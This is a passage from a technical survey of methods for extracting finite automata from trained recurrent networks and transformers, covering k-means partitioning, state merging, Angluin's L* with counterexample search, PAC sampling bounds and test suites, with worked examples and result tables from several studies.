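Omlin and Giles try increasing values of q, starting at 2, and stop at the first automaton that classifies all the training strings correctly. They tested this rule on a random ten-state automaton, with 25 networks for each of five training sets. With 1,000 training strings, the networks misclassified an average of 4.59% of random 1,000-symbol strings. The first automata to fit the training strings misclassified 0.02%, while those from larger values of q that also fitted them misclassified 4.41%. With 300 training strings, the three figures were 25.89%, 12.39% and 24.93%, and with 50 the rule had no clear advantage.

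These error rates measure accuracy on the task. If the networks were wrong on 4.59% of the long strings and the chosen automata on 0.02%, the two must have disagreed on at least 4.57%. The rule selects small automata that fit the training data, which is sensible if the aim is to recover the grammar, but it does not involve comparing their answers with the network's on other strings.

In *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), Cohen, Caciularu and colleagues run k-means with increasing K and take the smallest K for which the automaton agrees with the network on more than 99% of validation strings. I think this is the better rule for anyone who wants to know what the network does, though how much it guarantees depends on the validation strings. An automaton built from 51 equal regions of the one-unit network's activation space would pass the 99% test on long random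 strings but still be wrong on about one in 102.

A third approach is to choose K too large on purpose and let minimisation remove the surplus states. Wang and colleagues found in 2017 that this is safer than choosing K too small. If one cluster covers two states that the network distinguishes, the majority rule has to discard one of two real transitions, and no later step can restore it. Partly in response to John Kolen's argument that extraction can produce states the network does not have, they trained ten second-order networks on each Tomita language, starting from different random hidden states, and ran the extraction for every K from 3 to 15. The share of the 130 extractions per language that gave a fully accurate automaton ranged from 50% for language 3 to 100% for language 1, with an average of 75%. For most languages, accuracy was poor and erratic when K was below 8.

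The automata for languages 3, 4 and 7 had one or two more states than the correct ones because they also enforced a minimum length of three symbols. This minimum was not part of the grammar, but all the training strings met it. The extraction was useful here because it revealed a rule that came from the training data and that nobody meant to teach.

In the same study, one extracted automaton had high accuracy but almost no fidelity to its network on long strings. After 70 epochs on language 4, the network classified every test string of up to 15 symbols correctly, but fewer than 1% of strings with 200 symbols. The automaton classified all the 200-symbol strings correctly, so it disagreed with the network on more than 99% of them.

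How well k-means works may also depend on the kind of network. In a 2018 comparison, Wang and colleagues obtained correct automata for languages 5 and 6 only from second-order networks and a related design that also multiplies the effects of the input and the hidden state. The method failed on simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs (which are gated like LSTMs), even though all had learned their training strings perfectly. The study suggests that gates may let a network distinguish states that are close together in activation space, which would make distance the wrong basis for clustering.

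The architecture can't be the whole explanation, at least for simple recurrent networks. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) also ran k-means on the activations of simple recurrent networks and recovered the correct automata for languages 5 and 6. They used 20 clusters and trained on 100,000 strings of 100 symbols, with a label for every prefix. For these languages, the 2018 study used at most 15 clusters and strings of at most 12 symbols. More clusters, more training data or both could account for the difference.

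Another way to avoid the choice is to start with a coarse partition and split a region only when a counterexample requires it, as Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav do in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*.

### Merging the states of a tree

Merrill and Tsilivis work in the opposite direction, starting with far too many states and merging them. They first build a prefix tree, an automaton with a separate state for every prefix of a set of sample strings. The network provides an "accept" or "reject" label and a hidden vector for each prefix. The tree reproduces the network's labels on these prefixes and rejects every other string.

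The algorithm then merges two states if they have the same label and their vectors point in nearly the same direction. The vectors' cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, must be above 1 − κ, where κ is usually 0.01. The merged state keeps the transitions of both. Merging creates loops, which let the automaton handle strings of any length. If a state ends up with two transitions for the same symbol, a standard construction can turn the automaton back into a DFA. The last step is to minimise the automaton.

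The one-unit network shows why the condition on labels matters. Cosine similarity is useless for single positive numbers, which all point the same way, so suppose the algorithm merges states with the same label if their values of h differ by less than 0.4. Take the sample strings 110 and 01:

| Prefix | h | Label | Merged state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | reject | A |
| 0 | 0 | reject | A |
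| 110 | 0.375 | reject | A |
| 1 | 0.5 | accept | B |
| 01 | 0.5 | accept | B |
| 11 | 0.75 | accept | B |

The tree has transitions from the empty prefix to 0 and to 1, from 0 to 01, from 1 to 11, and from 11 to 110. After merging, these become the four transitions of the exact two-state DFA, so two strings were enough to recover it. The value 0.375 is closer to 0.5 than to 0, but its label differs from that of 0.5, so the algorithm avoids the mistake that results from using three equal regions.

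A threshold of 0.1 would leave four states. No transition would then lead out of the state for 110, because the sample contains no strings that extend 110, and the automaton would wrongly reject 1101. A strict threshold needs more sample strings, but a loose one can merge states that should stay separate. For language 2, Merrill and Tsilivis found that κ = 0.5 produced an automaton that accepted only the empty string, while κ = 0.01 gave a correct automaton with many redundant states, which minimisation then removed.

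There is also a theoretical reason to keep κ small. The networks' units take values between −1 and 1, and long training tends to push them towards these two extremes. An idealized network, with every unit at exactly −1 or 1, would be a DFA, like Minsky's nets of on-off units. If each hidden vector, scaled to length 1, is within a distance ε of its idealized version, then two vectors of d units that pass the similarity test belong to the same state of the idealized network when √κ < √2(1/√d − ε). For 100 units and κ = 0.01, this condition requires ε to be below about 0.029.

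In the main experiment, Merrill and Tsilivis built each tree from 300 strings of length 10 and tested the resulting automata on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. They used five random samples per language. For languages 1 to 6, both merging and k-means found the correct automaton every time. For language 7, merging found it three times out of five and averaged 99.62% accuracy, while k-means got 57.35%. The networks had reached 100% accuracy in separate tests on long strings, so accuracy is also a reasonable measure of fidelity here.

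Merging clearly beat k-means on only one of the seven languages. A more practical advantage of merging is that users don't have to guess the number of states, although they still have to choose κ. Merrill and Tsilivis leave extending the method to larger alphabets and automata with more states for future work.

### Training beyond perfect accuracy

The networks in that study reached 100% accuracy within one or two epochs, but Merrill and Tsilivis kept training them and extracted automata along the way. Although the network for language 6 was no more accurate after 20 epochs than after two, they needed far fewer sample strings to build a correct automaton from it. For languages 1 to 6, the number of states left after merging but before minimisation also tended to fall during training, with occasional sharp rises. Apparently the networks had stored several versions of the same state, and further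 training made those versions more alike.

This compression is easy to miss, because accuracy stays at 100% throughout. Because of it, a failed extraction may reflect when training stopped more than what the network can represent. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that growing weights push the units towards their extreme values, which would make the network more like a DFA, but they call this explanation speculative.

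*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) follows the process from the beginning on a simpler task, streaming parity, in which the network must report after each symbol whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s. The automata extracted at each epoch began with a few states and random outputs, then grew into a complete tree that fitted the training strings. Around the time the training error reached zero, the tree's states merged into a finite automaton, and the network began to answer correctly on all data.

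The paper uses continuity to explain why many vectors in a high-dimensional space end up in the same place. Suppose two strings should have the same output, and the network already gets one of them right. Nearby hidden vectors have similar outputs, so if training moves the other string's vector closer to that of the first, its output also gets closer to the correct one. Reducing the error can therefore pull the two vectors together, even though states are not part of the training objective.

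### Inputs without an alphabet

All these methods try every symbol in every state, so they need a finite alphabet. A network that reads temperatures or pressures does not have one, since almost every reading is a new number. The obvious remedy is to divide the input range into intervals and treat each interval as a symbol, which means partitioning the inputs as well as the hidden states.

*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends state merging to lattice automata, which have intervals on their transitions instead of single symbols. If inputs have several components, each transition has one interval per component, and together these form a box. The user first divides the inputs into finitely many classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers. The algorithm then builds a prefix tree in which inputs of the same class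 share a transition. For example, if four sequences begin with 1.4, 1.9, 2.3 and 3.39, they share a transition with the interval from 1.4 to 3.39. Each state also stores a box around all the hidden vectors that reached it. The algorithm merges states with the same label if the centres of their boxes point in similar directions.

To test the method, Slimi and colleagues adapted the Tomita languages to real numbers, replacing one symbol with numbers from 0 to 10 and the other with negative numbers down to −10. The extracted automata agreed with the networks on all test sequences for all seven languages, and had as many states as the smallest automata for the original versions, not counting dead states. These corrected results replace those of an earlier workshop version that contained programming errors.

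The test is easier than it sounds because only the sign of each number matters between −10 and 10, so a single cut at 0 turns every sequence back into a string over two symbols. Real data rarely have such a convenient cut. Slimi and colleagues give a way to detect a partition that is too coarse. If two sequences go through the same classes of input but the network accepts only one of them, the user should try a finer partition.

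For some networks, no finite partition is fine enough. The one-unit network has an exact two-state DFA when its inputs are 0 and 1, but no exact lattice automaton of this kind when its inputs can be any real number between 0 and 1. After two inputs, h is a quarter of the first plus half of the second. The network accepts 0.9 followed by 0.58, which gives h = 0.515, and rejects 0.8 followed by 0.58, which gives 0.49. A cut between 0.8 and 0.9 would separate these two sequences, but each smaller interval would still contain first inputs that need different cutoffs for the second, because the lowest second input that the network accepts changes continuously with the first.

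A master's thesis from the University of Bergen, *Building a finite state automaton for physical processes using queries and counterexamples*, tried extraction on data closer to engineering practice. It used LSTMs trained on sine waves, number sequences, and pressure data from an oil-well drilling simulator, and built the automata by querying the networks instead of grouping their hidden states. The automata were small and simple but generally performed worse than the LSTMs. Their performance fell as the problems became more complex and as the number of input intervals increased. With few intervals, some automata outperformed their LSTMs. More intervals describe the physical signal more precisely, but each one adds a letter to the alphabet and gives every state another transition that the extraction must get right.

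## Learning the automaton by querying the network

A partition method has to group hidden states before anyone knows which differences between them affect whether the network accepts a string. The algorithm L* uses only the network's outputs. It runs chosen strings through the network, records which ones the network accepts, and creates a new state only when the results prove that two prefixes need different states.

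*Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, an algorithm that can learn any unknown regular language exactly using two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a string is in the language. An equivalence query checks whether a DFA classifies every string correctly and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample, which is a string that the DFA misclassifies. In extraction, the unknown language is the set of strings that the network accepts.

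### The observation table

L* keeps an observation table whose rows are labelled by prefixes and whose columns are labelled by suffixes. Each entry is the network's classification of the prefix followed by the suffix. If two rows differ in some column, that column's suffix distinguishes the two prefixes, so by the Myhill–Nerode theorem they need different states. L* treats prefixes with identical rows as one state until it finds a suffix that distinguishes them.

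The upper part of the table holds prefixes that stand for states. The lower part holds the same prefixes with one more symbol, which show where the transitions lead. L* can build a DFA once the table has two properties:

- The table is closed if every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. Otherwise some transition leads to a state that the upper part lacks. L* then moves the prefix concerned to the upper part and adds its extensions below.
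- The table is consistent if, whenever two upper prefixes have the same row, adding the same symbol to both gives equal rows again. Otherwise one state would need two next states for the same symbol. L* then adds a column to separate the two prefixes. Its suffix is that symbol followed by the suffix on which the longer rows differ.

The resulting DFA is the hypothesis. It has one state for each distinct row in the upper part, and the row of the empty prefix is the start state. The column for the empty suffix labels each state as accepting or rejecting. Each symbol leads from the row of a prefix to the row of that prefix with the symbol appended.

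For the one-unit network, the first table has one upper row, for the empty prefix, and one column, for the empty suffix. The network rejects the empty string and 0 but accepts 1. No upper row matches the row for 1, so the table is not closed. L* moves 1 to the upper part and queries 10, which the network rejects, and 11, which it accepts. The rows for 10 and 11 each match an upper row, so the table is now closed. The resulting hypothesis is the exact two-state DFA, found after five membership queries.

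### A run with one counterexample

Suppose a network accepts exactly the strings without two consecutive 1s. It accepts the empty string, 0 and 1, so all three rows of the first table are the same. The table is closed and consistent, and the first hypothesis has a single state that accepts every string.

This hypothesis is wrong, and the equivalence query returns the counterexample 11. L* adds 11 and its prefix 1 to the upper part and fills in the new rows with the verdicts on 10, 110 and 111. The table is still closed, but it is no longer consistent. The empty prefix and 1 have the same row, since the network accepts both. Adding a 1 to each gives 1, which the network accepts, and 11, which it rejects. L* therefore adds a column for the suffix 1:

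| Part | Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by 1 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | (empty) | accept | accept | P |
| Upper | 1 | accept | reject | Q |
| Upper | 11 | reject | reject | R |
| Lower | 0 | accept | accept | P |
| Lower | 10 | accept | accept | P |
| Lower | 110 | reject | reject | R |
| Lower | 111 | reject | reject | R |

The three upper rows all differ and every lower row matches one of them, so the second hypothesis has three states, P, Q and R. From P, the start state, 0 leads back to P and 1 leads to Q. From Q, 0 leads to P and 1 leads to R. From R, both symbols lead back to R. A second equivalence query confirms this hypothesis, which is the smallest DFA for the language. The whole run uses membership queries on 11 different strings.

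L* always proposes the smallest DFA that fits all the answers so far, so each counterexample adds at least one state. If the smallest correct DFA has n states, L* finds it after at most n − 1 counterexamples. Weiss's doctoral thesis, *Neural Sequence Models* (2022), gives the running time as polynomial in the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample. If the language is not regular, no DFA is correct, and L* never stops proposing larger ones.

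A trained network can answer a membership query immediately by classifying the string. Equivalence queries are harder. No algorithm can answer them for some idealized networks, and for ordinary networks an exact check may have to visit more pairs of states than any computer can. Extraction therefore replaces the equivalence query with a limited search for counterexamples, and what it means for an automaton to pass depends on that search.

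### Comparing the hypothesis with a partition

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) were, as far as they knew, the first to apply L* to a trained network. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, they compare the L* hypothesis with a second automaton, which they build by partitioning the hidden states and using one representative per region, as Omlin and Giles did. If the two automata disagree on a string, at least one of them disagrees with the network on that string.

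A program explores both automata in parallel, starting from the network's initial hidden state and the hypothesis's start state. It pairs each region it reaches with the hypothesis's current state and explores each region only once. Two kinds of conflict can come up.

In a classification conflict, the network accepts the string read so far and the hypothesis rejects it, or vice versa. The program passes the string to L* as a counterexample.

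In a clustering conflict, two strings x and y lead to the same region of the partition but to different states of the hypothesis. The hypothesis is minimal, so there is a suffix s for which it accepts only one of xs and ys. According to the partition, xs and ys should be classified the same way. The program runs both through the network. If the network classifies either one differently from the hypothesis, that string is a counterexample. If both classifications match, the partition is too coarse, and the program has to separate the hidden states after x and y.

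To do this, it trains a support vector machine, a classifier that places a boundary (here a curved one) as far as possible from the nearest points on both sides. The boundary splits one region in two, so each refinement adds only one region, regardless of how many units the network has. The exploration then restarts. A later variant by Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud partitions the space with hyperplanes instead.

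For the one-unit network, L* proposes the exact DFA, and the partition starts as a single region. The program pairs this region with state A at h = 0. Reading 1 moves h to 0.5, which is in the same region, but moves the DFA to state B. The empty suffix distinguishes A from B, and the network agrees with the DFA in rejecting the empty string and accepting 1. The partition is therefore too coarse, so the program splits it at 0.25, halfway between 0 and 0.5. In the second exploration, h moves from 0.5 to 0.25 on reading 0 and to 0.75 on reading 1. If the lower region includes 0.25, no conflicts remain, and the program accepts the DFA.

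Yet the boundary is in the wrong place, because the string 110 gives h = 0.375, which is in the same upper region as 0.5 although the network rejects the string. The program never reaches this value because it stops exploring at 0.75, which is in a region it has already visited. The misplaced boundary does no harm here, because the method returns the DFA from L* and uses the partition only to look for counterexamples.

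The network's output settles every disagreement, so all the counterexamples are real. Actual inputs therefore justify every state of the final automaton, since L* separates two prefixes only when the network's outputs differ. A bad partition can add false states to an automaton built by clustering, but not to this one. Weiss and colleagues do not guarantee that the final automaton matches the network on all strings, because the algorithm accepts a hypothesis when it agrees with the partition, and both may be wrong in the same way.

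This can easily happen at the start. For the network that rejects two consecutive 1s, a program using a partition with one region would check only the empty string, 0 and 1 before accepting the one-state DFA. To prevent this, Weiss and colleagues supply one accepted and one rejected string, which the program tries on every hypothesis. They also make the first refinement much more aggressive, splitting the space along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting hidden states differ most, which gives up to 1,024 regions. When Weiss removed this first split and the extra test strings in later experiments, most extractions ended with the first hypothesis, and average agreement with the networks fell to between 54% and 75%.

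### Random strings and a PAC bound

A simpler substitute is to test the hypothesis on random strings. Any string on which the network and the hypothesis disagree serves as a counterexample for L*. If there is none, the procedure accepts the hypothesis. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, showed how many strings to test so that the result is probably approximately correct (PAC). This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the automaton disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of strings from the distribution used for testing. Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine applied this approach to neural networks in 2018.

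The number of strings follows from a short argument. Suppose the i-th hypothesis disagrees with the network with probability at least ε. A random string fails to reveal this with probability at most 1 − ε, so n independent strings all fail with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). Each new hypothesis is another chance to accept a bad one by luck, so the allowed risk has to shrink from round to round. If round i has a risk of at most δ/2^i, the total is at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 and so on, which never exceeds δ. Setting e^(−εn) equal to δ/2^i and solving for n gives:

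n(i) = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, testing the tenth hypothesis takes (2.996 + 6.931)/0.01 strings, or 993 after rounding up. All ten rounds take at most 6,813 strings, regardless of the number of units in the network. The procedure needs only the network's output for each string, so it works for any architecture, including the transformers studied in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024). *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same queries to check stated properties of a network.

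A PAC guarantee bounds the error only on the distribution from which the test strings are drawn. Suppose a network accepts the strings with balanced brackets over an alphabet of 26 letters and two brackets, and the hypothesis accepts only those without nested brackets. The two disagree only on balanced strings with nested brackets, which make up about one in 4,500 uniformly random strings of ten symbols, so the hypothesis is well within an error of 1%. The PAC bound holds even though the automaton doesn't capture nesting, the most important feature of the language.

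Random counterexamples also tend to be long, and Weiss and colleagues found that long ones often made the automaton much larger without making it generalise well. Their method therefore returns the shortest counterexample available. In one of Weiss's later experiments, on a network trained on strings with three kinds of bracket, random sampling gave a first counterexample of 57 symbols, and L* did not propose another hypothesis within the 400-second limit.

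A PAC guarantee also doesn't limit the size of the extracted automaton. In *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs*, Ghosh and Neider (2020) ran Mayr and Yovine's method with ε and δ both at 0.05, repeating each extraction 250 times. For a network trained to accept strings that contain an a, the method found the two-state DFA in 0.29 seconds on average. When they restricted the extraction to strings that also contain a b, the automata had 27.3 states on average, although four would have been enough for the intended language, and agreed with the network on 98.5% of test strings.

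### Test suites from software engineering

Software engineers have long faced a similar problem, which is to check whether a program behaves like a given state machine when they can only run it. In 1978, T. S. Chow described a way to build a suite of test strings from the machine itself. Each test string has three parts:

1. The first part takes the hypothesis to one of its states and usually adds one more symbol, so that the suite covers every transition.
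2. The middle part is any string of up to k symbols, which gives the network a chance to reach states that the hypothesis lacks.
3. The last part is a suffix from a set that tells all the states of the hypothesis apart.

If the hypothesis has n states and the network behaves like a DFA with at most n + k states, passing the whole suite proves that the two are equivalent. Unlike the PAC bound, this guarantee covers all strings, but it depends on the n + k limit, which is usually impossible to check.

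The bracket example shows the advantage over random strings. Suppose the hypothesis is correct for brackets nested up to five deep. To cover its transitions, the suite must include a string that opens five brackets and then a sixth. The options for the last part must include a suffix such as five closing brackets, because nothing else can distinguish the state with five open brackets from the dead state. With k = 1, the middle part can be one more closing bracket, which gives a balanced string with six levels, on which the network and the hypothesis disagree.

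The drawback is the large number of tests. This hypothesis has seven states and 28 symbols, so covering its transitions takes 197 strings. Distinguishing its states takes six suffixes. The suite has up to 34,278 tests with k = 1 and up to 960,966 with k = 2, and each further increase of k by one multiplies the number by about 28. A common compromise is to use random middle parts instead of all of them.

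Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, combined L* with tests guided by the hypothesis automaton and found counterexamples to automata produced by other extraction methods. Stronger tests can change the result even when the first automaton looks perfect. In *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) extracted an eight-state automaton with 100% accuracy from one network, then extracted a ten-state automaton when they used stronger tests.

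### Speed, size and agreement

Weiss and colleagues first tested their method on the seven Tomita languages, using a two-layer GRU with 100 hidden units for each. The method found the correct automaton for each language in under two seconds, including languages 5 and 6, for which Wang and colleagues had failed to get correct automata from GRUs by clustering.

These automata are tiny, so Weiss later ran a larger experiment on 30 random DFAs with five or ten states and three or five symbols. Weiss trained three two-layer LSTMs and three two-layer GRUs on each DFA, 180 networks in total, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. The comparison included two older approaches, k-means and a grid. For k-means, Weiss used up to 31 clusters with no time limit and kept the automaton that agreed best with the network on test strings. The grid approach, with two intervals per unit, had 500 seconds and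 often produced an incomplete automaton, with no transition for some symbols. The table shows averages for the languages with ten states and three symbols. Agreement with the network is measured on random strings of 1,000 symbols.

| Network and hidden units | Network's accuracy | L*: states | L*: agreement | k-means: states | k-means: agreement | Grid: states | Grid: strings it can classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
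| LSTM, 50 | 91% | 67.8 | 88% | 6.4 | 67% | 77,538 | 31% |
| LSTM, 100 | 99% | 23.4 | 99% | 12.0 | 74% | 83,402 | 2% |
| LSTM, 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 11.6 | 89% | 64,720 | 0% |
| GRU, 50 | 94% | 76.2 | 92% | 12.4 | 83% | 100,417 | 14% |
| GRU, 100 | 100% | 23.3 | 100% | 10.5 | 94% | 103,488 | 6% |
| GRU, 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 10.0 | 98% | 82,378 | 0% |

The largest networks, with 500 units, gave the smallest automata. The size of the automaton L* learns depends on how simple the network's language is, and these networks had learned the ten-state languages essentially without error.

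The grid fails because it has too many regions. Fifty units with two intervals each already give 2^50, so the search keeps visiting new regions until time runs out. The gap between k-means and L* is smaller than it appears from the table. On GRUs trained on the five-state languages, k-means did as well as L*. In all ten cases with 100-unit GRUs in the table, k-means did best with 31 clusters, the most Weiss tried, so more clusters might have narrowed the gap. Weiss leaves open why k-means did so much worse on LSTMs than on GRUs.

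Finding counterexamples is harder for balanced brackets. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on about 44,700 strings over 26 letters and two brackets, with nesting up to 11 deep, until both networks classified every string correctly. They then ran L* for 400 seconds with their own method of finding counterexamples, and again with random strings. With their method, nearly every counterexample added one more level of nesting to the automaton. The automata reached eight levels and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. With random strings, the automata reached two levels for the GRU and three for the LSTM, with 87.12% and 94.19% agreement. Random strings are enough for easier languages. Using up to 1,000 per query, they recovered all seven Tomita languages in about ten seconds each.

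### Mistakes behind perfect test scores

While extracting from the GRU trained on brackets, the method also found an unbalanced string that the network accepts. This kind of discovery was common. Weiss and colleagues trained three other networks to 100% accuracy on 20,000 or 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, and gave each extraction 400 seconds:

| Network | What it should accept | A string it wrongly accepts | States in the last automaton |
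|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Simple email addresses | 25.net | 134 |
| LSTM | Letters mixed with the digits 1 to 5, all present and in order | aca11 | 118 |
| GRU | Lists in square brackets, with commas between the items | [S, | 441 |

The method found the first of these strings, which has no @ sign, in 1.6 seconds. Random sampling found no counterexample for the email network in 400 seconds, apart from the one the researchers had supplied. For the digits, L* proposed the correct automaton for the task after 9.5 seconds, and the search took another 85 seconds to find a string on which the network differs from it.

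The test sets missed these errors because the same generators produced both the test and training data. The test sets contained correct strings, random strings and slightly altered correct ones, which the networks had learned to classify. L* instead chooses each string to reveal a difference between two states. Weiss and colleagues advise "extreme caution" in treating test scores as evidence of what a network has learned.

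### When the automaton keeps growing

Each mistake of this kind makes the automaton larger. Suppose the network that rejects two consecutive 1s makes a single mistake and accepts 0110. To recognize that string, an exact DFA needs separate states for the empty prefix, 0, 01, 011 and 0110, because each has continuations that no other prefix shares. It still needs the three original states for all other strings, so the total rises from three to eight. A single mistake on a string of 20 symbols would raise it to 24.

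A network that generalises badly makes many such mistakes, and L* cannot ignore them as noise. Weiss and colleagues report automata with more than 30,000 states for some networks.

The growing table also slows L* down. With 810 states and ten symbols, the table has at least 8,101 rows, and each new suffix can require a membership query for every row. Weiss measured the effect on 40 networks that had reached only 74% to 79% accuracy on random languages with ten states and ten symbols. After 50 seconds, the extracted automata averaged 113 to 141 states, depending on the type and size of network. After 1,000 seconds they averaged 728 to 830 states, but their agreement with the networks on long strings had risen by only three to five percentage points. Equivalence queries took less than 1.5 seconds on average, but in every 1,000-second run L* needed at least 314 seconds to turn a single counterexample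 into a new hypothesis.

A practical extraction therefore needs a time limit, and the meaning of the result depends on whether and when the time runs out. An automaton that the method accepts has at least passed a search for counterexamples. If the time runs out during a search, the last hypothesis has passed only part of it. If it runs out while L* is processing a counterexample, the method returns a hypothesis that a counterexample has already shown to be wrong. With the email network, L* proposed a 134-state automaton after 178 seconds, received a counterexample about four seconds later, and ran out of time while processing it. The automaton was hardly better than chance on the training strings.

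With random sampling, stopping early also removes the PAC guarantee. One can still calculate a weaker error bound from the number of counterexamples in the last sample, but Ghosh and Neider found that this bound can exceed 1, which makes it uninformative. Muškardin and colleagues sometimes replace L* with an algorithm by Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani, which takes more rounds to reach the same automaton and so offers more points at which to stop.

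An unfinished automaton may still agree closely with the network. The 441-state automaton for the lists agreed with its network on every training string and every random string that Weiss and colleagues tried. Any exact DFA for that network needs at least 441 states, because the network's classifications show that all the states L* found are different. A DFA for the lists themselves needs six.

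## Extraction from transformers and for nested languages

L* needs only a network's classifications of strings, so it also works on transformers. But the counterexample search that Weiss and colleagues added to it partitions a space of hidden states, which transformers don't have, so researchers have partitioned another vector instead. Nested languages such as balanced brackets cause a separate problem, because the DFA gains states with every level of nesting and grows without limit. Researchers have addressed this by replacing the DFA with a machine that reads trees.

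### What can replace the hidden state

If two prefixes lead a recurrent network to the same hidden state, the network processes any continuation of them identically, because each new state depends only on the previous state and the next symbol. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that a model needs recurrence to express arbitrary state updates of this kind. A transformer computes its output for each prefix from all the prefix's symbols, in a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so a state that first appears near the top is available to few layers.

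A transformer can also reach the right final state without stepping through the earlier ones. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studied language models that had to report where objects end up after a series of rearrangements. Some models combined neighboring rearrangements, then combined the results into longer runs. Others first worked out whether the overall rearrangement was odd or even, which ruled out some of the possible results.

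In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene use the activations just before the output layer as the state. The output layer then corresponds to the labels on an automaton's states. The rest of the transformer maps a whole prefix to its final state, and no part of it corresponds to a single transition.

This choice has a weakness that a recurrent hidden state does not. Suppose a transformer's last vector stores only whether to accept or reject the prefix. In the language of strings without two consecutive 1s, the empty prefix and the prefix 1 need different states, but the transformer accepts both, so they have the same vector and no boundary can separate them. Adriaensen and Maene's main experiment avoids this by training the transformers to predict the correct automaton's state after every symbol, which forces different states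 to have different vectors.

A transformer may also give equivalent prefixes dissimilar vectors. On the streaming parity task, *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* found that a transformer's hidden vectors did not merge during training, although its attention patterns did, much as a recurrent network's hidden vectors do. Extraction methods that merge similar vectors could therefore fail to recognize that such prefixes are equivalent.

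The opposite error is to find states that training did not create. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states, grouped the activations into four clusters, and compared the transitions between clusters with those of the process. A score of 0 meant a perfect match. When the symbols gave clear evidence of the process's state, the trained transformers scored 0.114 and untrained ones 0.120, while shuffled cluster labels scored 0.379. Most of the structure therefore came from the input and the architecture. When the symbols gave weaker evidence, trained transformers did modestly better than untrained ones, scoring 0.221 against 0.271.

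### Working through a recurrent stand-in

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, put a second network between the transformer and the automaton. Their transformers are classifiers of the BERT type, which add a special marker to the start of each string and base the verdict on the marker's final vector. The extraction has three steps:

1. Train a transformer to classify strings.
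2. Train a recurrent network to give the same verdicts and to end each string with a hidden state close to the marker's vector. It reuses the transformer's output layer unchanged.
3. Apply Weiss and colleagues' method to the recurrent network.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for the detour: a transformer has no explicit state, and it is "non-deterministic" because the vector for a symbol depends on the symbol's position. The second reason is weak, since a trained transformer still classifies the same string the same way every time, and L* requires nothing more.

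Adriaensen and Maene object that the resulting automaton is aligned with the stand-in and not with the transformer, and that the stand-in is unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues concede part of this themselves. They call the state transitions a "simulation" and acknowledge that the DFA comes from the stand-in. They also report how often the stand-in and the DFA each agree with the transformer, which makes it possible to test the objection:

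| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Stand-in agrees with transformer | DFA agrees with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1, 2, 4 and 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tomita 3 | 92.17% | 89.95% | 97.31% |
| Tomita 5 | 53.13% | 77.91% | 75.69% |
| Tomita 6 | 50.17% | 52.91% | 76.03% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.83% | 65.34% | 69.11% |
| Parity | 50.13% | 49.94% | 99.63% |

The objection makes little practical difference for the languages in the first row, because all three models classify the strings in the dataset the same way, and there are thousands of these strings at most.

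The parity row fits neither the objection nor the method. If the DFA agrees with the transformer on 99.63% of strings and the stand-in agrees with the transformer on only 49.94%, the DFA and the stand-in must disagree on at least 49.69%. The DFA is then a good description of the transformer but a poor description of the stand-in it was extracted from. A DFA could match the transformer if the transformer gave almost every string the same verdict, but a recurrent network should have been able to copy such a simple rule too. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the result.

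The objection still holds in a narrower form. L* queries the stand-in, so it can't discover a mistake that only the transformer makes, and it may add states for mistakes that only the stand-in makes. This weakens one of Zhang and colleagues' conclusions. They found automata with around 30 states for languages that the transformers had not fully learned, and took the size as evidence that transformers memorise sequences instead of learning the rule. But one of these automata, for divisibility by 3, disagrees with its transformer on 31% of strings, so its size may reflect the stand-in more than the transformer.

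Matching the vectors improves the DFA's agreement with the transformer. Without it, agreement fell from 76.03% to 51.04% for Tomita 6, and from 95.36% to 89.65% for brackets nested up to four deep. The marker's vector evidently contains information about the transformer's decisions that the verdicts on the training strings do not.

### Extracting from the transformer itself

Adriaensen and Maene apply the method of Weiss and colleagues directly, with L* extended to Moore machines. They trained one-layer transformers on 10,000 strings of 32 symbols for each of seven languages over 0 and 1, and tested them on 1,000 strings of 100 symbols. Each extraction had 30 seconds. In one experiment the training strings included both accepted and rejected ones, and in another only accepted ones. The scores below are averages over three networks and count only the last ten positions of each test string:

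| Language | Mixed training: accuracy | Mixed: machine agrees with network | Mixed: exact target found | Accepted strings only: accuracy | Accepted only: machine agrees with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: strings that start with 1 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 2 of 3 | 0.417 | 1.000 |
| Ones: only 1s | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3 of 3 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Grid 2: moves along two squares | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3 of 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
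| Grid 3: moves along three squares | 0.950 | 0.950 | 3 of 3 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
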